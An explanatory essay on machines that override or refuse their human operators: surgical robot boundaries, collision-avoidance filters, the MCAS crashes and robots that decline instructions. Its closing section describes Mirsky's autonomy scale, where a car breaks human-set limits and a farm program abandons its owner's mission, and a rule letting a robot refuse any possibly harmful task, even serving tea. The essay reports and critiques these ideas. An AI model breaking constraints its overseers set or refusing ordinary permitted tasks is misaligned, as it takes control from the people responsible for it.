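Abbott and colleagues measured this drawback with the Steady-Hand Robot, which engineers at Johns Hopkins University built for microsurgery. Users followed a curve more accurately with guidance, though not significantly faster. In other tasks, which the researchers intended to represent misplaced guidance, users had to work against it to reach a target away from the curve or go around an area in their way. Stronger guidance slowed them down in these tasks and slightly increased their errors.

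A forbidden region needs a one-sided version of the law, which removes only the part of the movement that would enter the region. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) treats this as an optimisation problem. In each control cycle, the robot considers only motions that keep the tool tip on the permitted side of a plane, and chooses the one closest to what the surgeon asked for. If the tip is 0.3 mm from the plane and the surgeon asks for 0.5 mm towards it and 0.4 mm sideways, the robot moves the tip 0.3 mm towards the plane and the full 0.4 mm sideways.

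Some robots have light, low-friction arms that move when pushed, so they enforce a boundary by pushing back with a simulated spring. The spring acts only once the tool has entered the forbidden region. If its stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre, a steady push of 6 newtons takes the tool 3 mm in. A designer can allow for this by placing the boundary some distance in front of what it protects, but then the surgeon meets resistance in tissue she could safely have cut.

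### Taking out tremor

Even a healthy, practised hand shakes. Most of this tremor is between about 8 and 12 cycles a second (hertz), and in fine work it can move the tip of an instrument by about a tenth of a millimetre. The movements a surgeon intends are mostly much slower, below about 2 hertz, so a filter can reduce the tremor by letting slow changes in position through and shrinking fast ones.

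Suppose a robot smooths the surgeon's movements by moving the tool to the hand's average position over the past tenth of a second. A 10-hertz tremor completes one full cycle in that time, so its swings to either side cancel out. A tremor at 8 hertz shrinks to about 23% of its size and one at 12 hertz to about 16%, while a deliberate back-and-forth movement at 1 hertz keeps about 98% of its size.

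Averaging delays the tool's response. The average over the past tenth of a second gives the hand's position about a twentieth of a second ago. If the hand moves steadily at 20 mm a second, the tool trails it by 1 mm and keeps moving for that last millimetre after the hand stops. A longer average removes slower tremor but adds more delay. Other filters of this type also add delay, because they can't distinguish the start of a deliberate movement from the start of a tremor swing until more of the movement has happened.

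Researchers can reduce the delay by modelling the tremor as a regular wave, predicting its next swing and subtracting only that. This works less well when the tremor's rhythm changes. A filter based on frequency also smooths fast movements that the surgeon intends, such as jerking an instrument away from an artery.

### Three ways to connect the hand to the tool

The surgeon and the Steady-Hand Robot hold the same instrument. The control law suppresses tremor even without a separate filter, because the force of a tremor changes direction before it can move the tool far. With k at 2, a tremor that pushes back and forth with 0.1 newtons ten times a second moves the tool only about 0.003 mm to either side. The same force held in one direction for a second moves it 0.2 mm.

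A handheld instrument has no robot arm to steady it. Instead, small motors between the handle and the tip move the tip to counter the tremor that the instrument's sensors detect. Engineers have added virtual fixtures to such instruments too, but the tip can move only a short way relative to the handle, so a large slip of the hand still moves the tip.

In a teleoperated system such as the da Vinci, the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. The software can filter out tremor and scale movements down. At a ratio of 5 to 1, scaling reduces a 0.1 mm tremor to 0.02 mm without adding delay, but the surgeon has to move her hands five times as far for every intended movement.

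No mechanical link connects the surgeon's hand to the instrument, so the instrument can stop at a boundary while the hand keeps moving. Designers can simulate a wall at this boundary through the surgeon's controls, the instrument, or both. Abbott and colleagues found that a wall at the controls was best at blocking the user's commands to enter the forbidden region, and that a wall at the instrument was best at resisting disturbances there.

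### Whether accuracy helped patients

Much of the clinical evidence comes from knee replacement, where researchers can compare the finished joint with the plan. In a partial knee replacement with the Mako robot, the surgeon chooses the implant's size and position on a model made from a CT scan, and the software calculates which bone to remove. She then guides the cutter by hand. If she tries to cut outside the planned zone, the arm resists and a sound warns her. If she forces the cutter out of the zone, it shuts off.

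The earlier robot Acrobot worked on the same principle. Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, randomly assigned 27 patients (28 knees) to surgery with Acrobot or to conventional surgery. All 13 robotic knees were within 2° of the planned alignment, compared with 6 of the 15 conventional ones.

*Seven year follow up of a PRCT* (Henckel, Alsop and colleagues, 2012) examined the 22 surviving patients who still had their original implants. The robotic group averaged 183 out of 200 on a standard knee score, and the conventional group averaged 138. The comparison leaves out three conventional knees that surgeons had replaced again because of pain, and one robotic knee replaced after an injury, so it probably makes conventional surgery look better than it was. But each group had only 11 patients, and the researchers used a paired test, which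 suits two measurements of the same patient better than two separate groups.

*Improved Accuracy of Component Positioning with Robotic-Assisted Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* (2016) reports accuracy results from a larger trial in Glasgow, which assigned 139 patients to Mako or to conventional partial replacement. Depending on the angle measured, 48% to 80% of the robotic implants were within 2° of the target, against 19% to 31% of the conventional ones.

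The benefit to patients was less clear. Blyth, Anthony and colleagues (2017), in *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, found that pain scores over the first eight weeks were 55% lower in the robotic group. By three months, pain was similar in both groups, and after a year knee scores did not differ significantly. The early difference in pain also missed the stricter significance threshold the researchers calculated to allow for testing ten outcomes. The two groups also received different implants, which could account for some of the difference.

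Partial replacement with a robot looks better over a longer period. *Robotic arm-assisted medial compartment knee arthroplasty is a cost-effective intervention* followed the Glasgow patients for ten years and found a lower risk of repeat surgery in the robotic group. Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, combined 34 studies and found that the odds of a repeat replacement were about half as high with a robot. But only seven of the studies were randomised, and one retrospective study supplied just over half of the 68,196 knees. Surgeons who do few partial replacements have a larger share of them redone, so part of the difference may come from how experienced the surgeons are at hospitals that buy robots.

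The strongest test of robotic total knee replacement is RACER-Knee, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026. Surgeons at ten UK hospitals operated on 339 patients, using either the Mako robot or conventional instruments. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that both groups received the same type of implant and that sham incisions kept patients from knowing which operation they had. The leg's alignment differed from the plan by 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° with conventional instruments.

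After a year, patients rated how far they could forget about their artificial joint. HealthDay's *Robotic Arm-Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) reports average scores of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without. The adjusted difference was −1.5 points (95% confidence interval −7.5 to 4.5), so the 12-point benefit that researchers designed the trial to detect now looks very unlikely. A 2021 review of 16 studies by Zhang, Ndou and colleagues, *Robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty is associated with improved accuracy*, had linked this kind of surgery to better patient-reported results.

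Robotic operations also took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Stryker, which makes Mako, paid the extra cost of robotic surgery in the trial but took no part in the analysis. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, so a difference in repeat operations could still appear.

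One likely explanation is that the plans are imperfect. A boundary makes the cuts match the plan more closely, which has limited value if surgeons don't know the best implant position for a particular knee. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two chief investigators, said surgeons need to understand the ideal position better before they can take full advantage of the robot's precision.

None of these trials tested the boundary alone, because the robot also adds planning and tracking. To isolate the boundary's effect, researchers would have to compare the same robot with the boundary switched on and off.

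### When the tissue has moved

A boundary drawn from a scan is accurate only while the tissue stays where the scan showed it. The method suits bone because bone keeps its shape. In the Glasgow trial, surgeons fixed reflective markers to the thigh bone and shin bone, and cameras tracked the markers so that the boundary moved with the leg. If a marker works loose, the boundary follows the marker instead of the bone.

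Soft tissue stretches, swells and shifts as the surgeon cuts it. If a boundary lies 2 mm in front of an artery and the artery then moves 3 mm towards the tool, the surgeon could cut 1 mm into the artery before she felt any resistance. She might also be paying less attention because she trusts the boundary. Rosenberg listed being able to concentrate less on the task as one of the advantages of using a ruler.

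*Forbidden region virtual fixtures from streaming point clouds* (2014) describes how a computer can build forbidden regions in real time from sensor data, and reports a test of the method on a surgical robot. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018) cites several attempts to make virtual fixtures that follow a beating heart.

But a moving boundary can push the surgeon's tool even while she is holding still. Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena, in *Dynamic frictional constraints in translation and rotation*, warn that this could reduce her control and endanger the patient. They discuss constraints based on friction, which resists movement without causing it.

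### Crossing the boundary on purpose

If a vessel starts to bleed on the far side of the boundary, a surgeon can push through a soft fixture but not a hard one. Abbott and colleagues accept that a user may need to cross a forbidden region, but they are unsure whether a region that yields still counts as forbidden. Rosenberg's button would let the surgeon through after a moment's delay, but it would also remove the protection from everything else behind the boundary.

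Mako takes a middle course by letting the surgeon force the arm over the boundary but shutting off the cutter there. This is reasonable if the patient bleeds, since the surgeon needs a clamp rather than a bone cutter and can move the arm aside to reach in. Stopping a bone cutter is also fairly safe, unlike stopping partway through some other steps in an operation. A hard boundary would be a more serious problem for a surgeon at a console, because her hands are away from the patient and a colleague at the table might have to withdraw the instruments before reaching the bleed.

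Several people decide where the boundary goes and what it does. In the Glasgow trial, a technician prepared the three-dimensional model from the scan, the surgeon chose the size and position of the implant, and the software calculated the volume of bone to remove. The manufacturer had decided what would happen at the boundary. The surgeon was responsible for the plan, but an error in the model could have put the boundary in the wrong place. To give operators more control, Rosenberg proposed a workstation where they could build their own fixtures for unfamiliar tasks.

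### Whether a limit chosen in advance is an override

When Mako's arm resists a push, it overrides the command from the surgeon's hand. But the surgeon chose the plan that the arm is enforcing, so one could argue that the plan is the real command and that the arm is obeying her.

Whether this argument works depends on why her hand departs from the plan. Tremor is involuntary, so removing it does not override her choices, though the filter also delays movements she intends. If her hand slips, the arm helps her carry out the plan she still wants to follow. But if she has seen something unexpected in the knee and changed her mind, the arm is holding her to an outdated decision. A force sensor may record the same push whether she slipped or changed her mind.

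A surgeon sets a boundary before an operation because she expects her hand to be less exact than the boundary. Her judgement, however, should be better during the operation than before it, because by then she has seen the tissue. The robot should therefore resist her hand at the boundary but let her cross it when she deliberately changes her mind. Odysseus, by contrast, had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he expected the Sirens' song to ruin his judgement.

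A soft fixture only partly distinguishes a deliberate crossing from a slip, since a hard slip can also push through it. A separate control, such as a pedal, distinguishes them better, because a slip of the hand does not press it. If the surgeon cannot lift the limit, it overrides her once she decides to cross it, even though she set it herself.

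## Taking control to prevent a collision

Drivers and pilots meet obstacles that nobody marked in advance, unlike a knee surgeon, who can set a boundary before the operation. The danger of an obstacle also depends on how fast they are approaching it. A machine that prevents collisions therefore has to calculate, many times a second, whether the person's current command would make a collision unavoidable. Most such machines wait until very late to intervene.

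### The safety-filter rule

A safety filter steps in only when an operator's command would lead to a forbidden state. It then replaces that command with the closest one that still lets the machine avoid the obstacle.

The filter has to look ahead because a crash can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car 10 m from a wall at 54 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Engineers use the term "safe set" for all the states from which a crash can still be avoided, and the filter is meant to keep the machine inside that set.

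Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s², but they take 0.3 seconds to act. The car covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m during the delay and 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 m while braking, so it needs about 18.6 m to stop. With 40 m left, the driver can hold the speed, brake or accelerate, and the filter does nothing. At 18.6 m, about 1.2 seconds before impact, full braking is the only command that still avoids the collision, so the filter applies the brakes.

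Just before that point, the filter may change only part of a command. Suppose it checks ten times a second and 20.5 m remain. If the driver holds the speed, 19 m will remain at the next check, which is enough to stop. If the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², the car will then need 19.2 m to stop but have slightly less than 19 m. The filter would cut the acceleration to just under 2 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

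Stopping in a straight line is an easy escape to calculate. For more complicated machines, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes predictive safety filters, which search for a backup path that ends in a state known to be safe. If the operator's command leaves no such path, the filter substitutes the closest command that leaves one. The search can miss an escape that exists, and the filter then overrides the operator needlessly. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) addresses this with a filter that tries many sequences of commands and intervenes only when a safe one is unlikely to exist.

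The safety check uses the same calculation for a racing driver and a learner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents this as an advantage, since engineers can build the check without knowing whether a person or a program will give the commands.

### The cost of waiting

A late trigger leaves the operator in charge for as long as possible. Most drivers who are 25 m from a stationary car are about to brake, and a filter that acted at that distance would override many people who didn't need it. Waiting also gives the sensors more time to confirm that the obstacle is real.

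But a filter that intervenes at the last moment depends on accurate figures. If the brakes in the example take 0.1 seconds longer than expected, the car needs 1.5 m more than it has and hits the other vehicle at about 18 km/h. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits at about 38 km/h. A designer can add a margin, but every extra metre brings the intervention closer to the point where an attentive driver would have acted anyway.

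The filter can also intervene gradually. A control barrier function limits how fast the machine may use up its spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. A common version caps this rate, in metres per second, at a fixed multiple of the spare distance in metres. At a steady 15 m/s, the car uses up 15 m of spare distance each second. If the multiple is 1, the filter starts to slow the car when the spare distance falls to 15 m, which is 33.6 m from the obstacle. If the multiple is 5, it starts at 21.6 m and slows the car more sharply.

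People may prefer a gentler override even though it acts earlier. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared a smooth filter with a conventional one and with no assistance in motorsport driving. The smooth filter improved drivers' sense of agency, comfort and satisfaction compared with the conventional one. Compared with unassisted driving, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing agency or comfort. This suggests that waiting longer doesn't always make an override more respectful, because a sudden last-moment correction can feel like a bigger loss of control. Commuters might react differently, though, because racing drivers push their cars close to the limit on purpose.

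### When the driver means to steer

The braking calculation assumes that the driver can avoid a collision only by stopping. Suppose the driver has seen the stationary vehicle and intends to move 2 m sideways into an empty lane. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes about 0.9 seconds, or 13.4 m at 15 m/s. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it takes 26.8 m, while stopping takes about 65 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it. At that speed, a filter that considers only braking would intervene almost 40 m before the driver needed to start swerving.

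Braking can also leave too little grip for the swerve. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² of acceleration in total and the brakes use 8 m/s², only about 4 m/s² remains for steering. A filter could count the swerve as an escape, but it would have to detect that the next lane was empty. If the driver then failed to steer, the car would have to do so itself, since by then it could no longer stop in time.

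### Fighter jets that pull up

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same reasoning to the ground. It compares a terrain map with the path the jet would follow if it pulled up, and takes control when that path is about to meet the ground. For example, a jet diving at 45° at 250 m/s, and pulling up at about four times the acceleration of gravity, loses roughly 470 m of height before it levels out. The pilot can keep diving until the jet is down to that height plus a margin.

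Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). This can happen, for example, when hard manoeuvres make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction, or when a busy pilot fixates on a target, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, says the system that automatically pulls the aircraft up should activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early would interfere with their work.

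Auto-GCAS works without any action from the pilot, but Defence Blog reports that it has an override function. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes a video of one rescue, which was considered the fourth confirmed save. An unconscious pilot has no competing plan, so this is one of the clearest cases for letting the system take control.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves and 13 pilots, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Both organisations helped to develop it. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have recovered. There is little doubt, though, when an F-16 on a training flight is seconds from the ground with no sign of a recovery, since no pilot would intend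 to crash. The counts leave out unnecessary pull-ups, so they cannot show how often the system interferes with flying.

A newer filter on the VISTA F-16, a research aircraft, takes over more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how it mixes the commands of a human or AI pilot with those of a backup controller. The mixture depends on how close the aircraft is to the edge of its safe set, and at the edge the backup has full control.

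### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, then brakes, and it adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. These systems are far more common than Auto GCAS. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, 20 carmakers had fitted them to at least 95% of their vehicles in the US by the end of 2023.

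There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking helps. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the systems reduce front-to-rear crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25% to 27%. NHTSA expects its stricter standard to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year.

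The rule requires a car traveling at up to 80 km/h to stop without touching a vehicle ahead if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes. The automatic braking system must also work outside the tested range, at up to 145 km/h when approaching a vehicle and 73 km/h when approaching a pedestrian. The comparable UN rule, Regulation No. 152, allows contact at low speed in some tests.

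Carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement would force cars to brake before their sensors could confirm the danger. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car at 80 km/h needs 37.5 m to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact. Allowing a small bump would make room for small braking errors, but it would add little time to confirm the danger. A car that may hit the vehicle ahead at 10 km/h can start braking only half a metre later, which gives its sensors about 0.02 seconds more.

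Honda and Nissan also objected that early braking doesn't account for drivers who could steer out of the way. NHTSA replied that steering works only if there is an adjacent lane with enough space and the driver can control the car at that speed. It added that the rule doesn't specify what the system must do when the driver steers. Manufacturers can therefore design the system to release the brakes when the driver turns the wheel firmly. That seems a sensible compromise, since a driver who has done nothing 1.7 seconds before impact is probably not planning to swerve, while one who is already turning has at least noticed a hazard.

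NHTSA and the UN have different rules for switching off automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation No. 152 allows a driver to switch the system off with at least two deliberate actions, and it must come back on the next time the car starts. NHTSA bans any control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except in police vehicles, whose drivers may need to ram a suspect's car. The system is allowed to shut itself off when, for example, the vehicle is towing a trailer without brakes, because hard braking could make it jack-knife.

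False alarms are the main argument for an off-switch. Suppose a car misreads one overpass in 100,000 as an obstacle. A driver who passes under 20 a day would have one false stop about every 14 years, but a million such cars would together make about 200 false stops a day. NHTSA's rule includes two false-alarm tests, one with a steel plate in the road and one with a gap between parked vehicles, but these can't represent everything a car meets in its lifetime.

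Land Line's *NHTSA* article says truckers have reported braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of these false alarms brought the truck to a complete stop in its lane. The complaints don't establish how often false alarms occur.

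The US standard for automatic emergency braking is still unsettled. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a challenge that a carmakers' association filed in January 2025, on hold since that February. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency now says that the technology has progressed less than it expected and that 2025 models have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking for data on false braking, although in 2024 it argued that well-designed systems would not brake falsely.

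### Ignoring the accelerator

Some drivers press the accelerator when they mean to brake. In an emergency braking system that treats a hard press of the accelerator as a sign that the driver has taken charge, this mistake would switch off the protection.

Pedal-error systems compare the driver's command with the car's surroundings. If a driver stopped 1.5 m from a shop window floors the accelerator and the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it hits the glass one second later at about 11 km/h. A startled driver may not realise the mistake in that time, but a sensor can detect the window before the car moves. Drivers almost never intend to accelerate hard into a shop, so refusing the command is rarely wrong.

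UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* describes a regulation for systems that detect objects in front of and behind the car to prevent sudden unwanted acceleration. It reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. Checking the command also protects a 30-year-old who makes the same mistake, so the higher rate isn't a reason for the system to watch older drivers more closely.

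The rule, UN Regulation No. 175, came into force on 23 June 2025, according to the UN treaty record. Its effect on crashes is not yet clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists work in 2026 towards a wider global regulation, including tests by Transport Canada, an analysis of Korean cases and plans for a driving-simulator experiment.

On rare occasions, a driver wants to accelerate into an obstacle. For example, someone trapped between the barriers of a level crossing should drive through the barrier before the train arrives. To a sensor, the barrier may look much like a shop window, so the driver needs a way to override the system.

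### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was also an automatic protection. It pushed the nose of the 737 MAX airliner down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing, FAA slammed for plane crashes* (2020).

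WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that investigators found the same failure in both flights. A single angle sensor gave false data, and MCAS forced the aircraft into repeated dives until the pilots could not pull out. MCAS was responding to a stall that wasn't happening, and because it acted repeatedly, correcting the aircraft once did not solve the problem.

Repeated interventions also undermine any limit on the size of each one. Suppose a system may move a control by 2 units at a time, and the crew can reverse only 1 unit before the system acts again. After four interventions, the control has moved by 5 units, although each intervention stayed within the limit.

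The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light. The pilots could cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, but they had to recognise what was happening in time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed official US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, together with the repeated MCAS activations, had made its hazard assessment wrong.

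Investigators disagreed about how much other failures mattered. The Indonesian report also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the sharp criticism this drew from the US and French agencies. Better flying might have saved one or both aircraft, but a system that can force an airliner into a dive should not depend on its crew quickly diagnosing a fault in a program they have never heard of.

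GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that Boeing later redesigned MCAS to activate only if both angle sensors agree, and only once in response to erroneous data. Pilots can now always overcome it with the control column.

### Hard and soft limits

Airliners also have more general limits that keep pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners use hard limits in normal operation. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft climbs only as steeply as the computers allow. Boeing has traditionally preferred soft limits, which make the controls heavier near the limit but let a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough exceed it.

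A hard limit helps a crew who must maneuver sharply, for example to avoid a mountain, because they can pull the controls back fully without working out how much is too much. A soft limit helps when the computers are wrong, or when damaging the aircraft is better than hitting the mountain. The choice depends partly on whether the pilot or the sensors are more likely to be wrong in an emergency.

Airbus reduces the risk of bad data by using three angle sensors, so that two good ones can outvote a bad one, and by relaxing the hard limits when the data become unreliable. Voting fails if two sensors freeze in the same wrong position, because they outvote the third. With only two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which. The redesigned MCAS can stay inactive when its two sensors disagree, because the crew can fly the aircraft without it. The original MCAS relied on one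 sensor, and pilots could not override it with the control column, as they could a soft limit.

### Why the others worked better

The harm a false alarm causes depends heavily on what the machine does next and whether it stops.

| System | What a false alarm does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The jet climbs when it didn't need to | Use the override function |
| Emergency braking | The car slows or stops in traffic | Steer, though the car's response depends on the maker; switch it off beforehand where the rules allow |
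| Pedal-error control | The car stays where it is or moves off slowly | Drive away from the supposed obstacle |
| Original MCAS | The airliner dives, then dives again | Cut power to the tail motor, if the crew recognise the fault |

A designer who can't make false alarms rare enough can sometimes choose an intervention that does little harm when triggered by mistake. An unnecessary climb usually takes a jet into empty sky, and a car that wrongly refuses to accelerate in a car park is mostly an inconvenience. MCAS, by contrast, moved the aircraft towards the ground shortly after take-off, when it had little height to spare.

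Independent sensing matters more as the intervention becomes more dangerous. *Physical AI* notes that a safety check works only if it has valid constraints, acts in time and fails independently enough of the system it checks. NHTSA's tests included cars that relied on a camera alone. Such cars can still prevent crashes, and a false stop is usually survivable. Relying on a single sensor was much more dangerous when the system could repeatedly push an aircraft into a dive. Even two sensors give less protection than expected if the same mechanic can miscalibrate both.

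Auto GCAS and emergency braking also act briefly, and the operator can take over again once the jet is clear of the ground or the car has stopped. MCAS used the same faulty sensor to trigger its interventions and to determine whether they had worked, so nothing the pilots did could make the program register that the danger was over. A machine can avoid this by counting its interventions and stopping when they don't change the reading or when the operator keeps undoing them.

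The operator's way of overriding the system also has to differ from the mistake the system guards against. Pulling harder on the column makes sense as an override for pilots, because a crew who pull with all their strength during a false stall warning probably mean it. Pressing harder wouldn't work as an override for pedal error, because a driver who has hit the wrong pedal will also press harder as the car speeds up. The driver trapped on the level crossing needs a different signal, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again, and has to know about it in advance.

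## Refusing, questioning or delaying an instruction

People who give a machine spoken or written instructions can explain their reasons, which a driver pressing a pedal cannot do, and the machine can object or ask questions. This exchange may reveal facts that change the right decision, such as a train approaching a level crossing, but it also gives people a way to mislead the machine.

### Five tests for an instruction

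Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it right now, given its other goals.
4. Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it would violate no principle the robot follows.

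Robots that explained their refusals had mostly needed only the first two tests, but the test of social role matters once a robot works among strangers. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes a hypothetical care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when it should have stayed in the common area. The resident may give it some instructions, but not one that takes it away from its post. To enforce this kind of limit, Briggs and Scheutz's program lets a supervisor give the robot ordinary instructions but lets only an administrator set certain reserved goals.

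The program has a single principle for permissibility, which allows the robot to refuse anything that might harm someone, including itself. In *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, published in The Conversation, Scheutz describes this as permission to refuse, not a duty. In the program, permission to refuse has the same effect as a duty to refuse, because the robot adopts a goal only if it has an obligation to do so and no permission to refuse.

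The principle also ignores how likely or how bad the harm is. Carrying hot tea might scald somebody, so a robot that knew this would refuse to serve tea. The program avoids such absurd refusals only because it contains very few rules about what causes harm. Ackerman writes in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that an action is acceptable if the robot doesn't know that it is dangerous.

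### The promise to catch the robot

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the program on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person told it to walk forward, towards the edge, the robot accepted the goal but stopped because its sonar found no surface ahead, and gave that as its reason. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot refused to start and objected that walking forward was unsafe. It now had a stored fact about the edge and a rule that walking off an edge might harm it. The person promised to catch it, the robot agreed, and at the next instruction it walked off the table into the person's arms.

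The promise to catch the robot worked because the rule about edges allows exceptions. None of the published rules makes the robot check whether the speaker can catch it or intends to. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

A promise therefore makes the step safe only if the speaker is trustworthy, and the test of social role doesn't establish that. A supervisor has the authority to give the instruction but may still be too slow to catch the robot. The robot could instead estimate reliability from the speaker's record, as Pepper did with its informants in the sticker game. If a fall is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, a robot using Pepper's counting method would have to see about a hundred promises kept, and none broken,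 before it stepped off.

Sometimes the robot can check a claim itself. In another demonstration Ackerman describes, a person tells the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows isn't solid. A robot could test whether the wall is solid by pushing it gently, but it can't test a promise to catch it unless it falls.

To judge a speaker's honesty, a robot also needs some idea of the speaker's intentions. Scheutz gives the example of a child who pretends to play catch with a robot beside an open window and then ducks, so that the ball flies out. Throwing a ball to a child is normally harmless, so the robot would have to recognise the trick to refuse.

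### Judging the plan behind the instruction

*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes building a robot that can refuse dangerous commands as a guide dog does, a skill known as intelligent disobedience. For example, a blind person who wants to reach a pharmacy across the road might say "hop up", the command that tells a stalled dog to move on, while a car is approaching. The paper divides the reasoning the robot needs into five steps.

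1. Global objectives: the robot has standing aims, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach the pharmacy.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how the handler expects to get there, for example by this crossing and not the next one.
4. Consistency check: it finds that stepping forward now would conflict with the handler's safety.
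5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict, such as waiting for the car to pass or leading the handler to another crossing.

Under this definition, a wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall is not intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't reason about where its user wants to go. The Nao wasn't either, because it objected to the edge without considering why anyone would want it to walk there.

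A robot that understands its handler's aim can suggest another way of achieving it. But it has to guess the aim correctly, and Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that plan-recognition programs work best in closed, predefined settings. A robot that wrongly guessed its handler was going to the bus stop instead of the pharmacy might lead them to the wrong crossing. The robot would also need to hold the handler back firmly enough to prevent an accident without causing a fall. Mirsky and Stone proposed the robot in their article but didn't build it.

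Mirsky's scale of machine autonomy runs from 0 to 5, and disobedience takes a different form at each level.

| Level | What disobedience means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, though a fault may look like it | A factory arm stops because its motor fails |
| 1 | Giving help the user didn't ask for | A grammar checker corrects a critical error after the user dismisses its suggestion |
| 2 | Ignoring an instruction | A robotic vacuum stops for a small animal although its owner tells it to continue |
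| 3 | Taking control for a limited time | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Breaking a constraint that people set | A self-driving car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis |
| 5 | Rejecting its mission | A farm-management program switches the farm to a different type of plant |

The scale is not entirely consistent. Mirsky also writes that at level 1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, but the grammar checker does not give the user that choice.

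The top two levels are the hardest to defend. Mirsky herself recommends clearly defined limits on what a machine may do and wants human designers to keep ultimate control. If the designers decide in advance that a car may speed in a medical emergency, the car is following a more detailed rule, not disobeying its constraints. Otherwise, it is deciding for itself which of its limits matter. The farm program goes further, because it no longer pursues the purpose its owner gave it.

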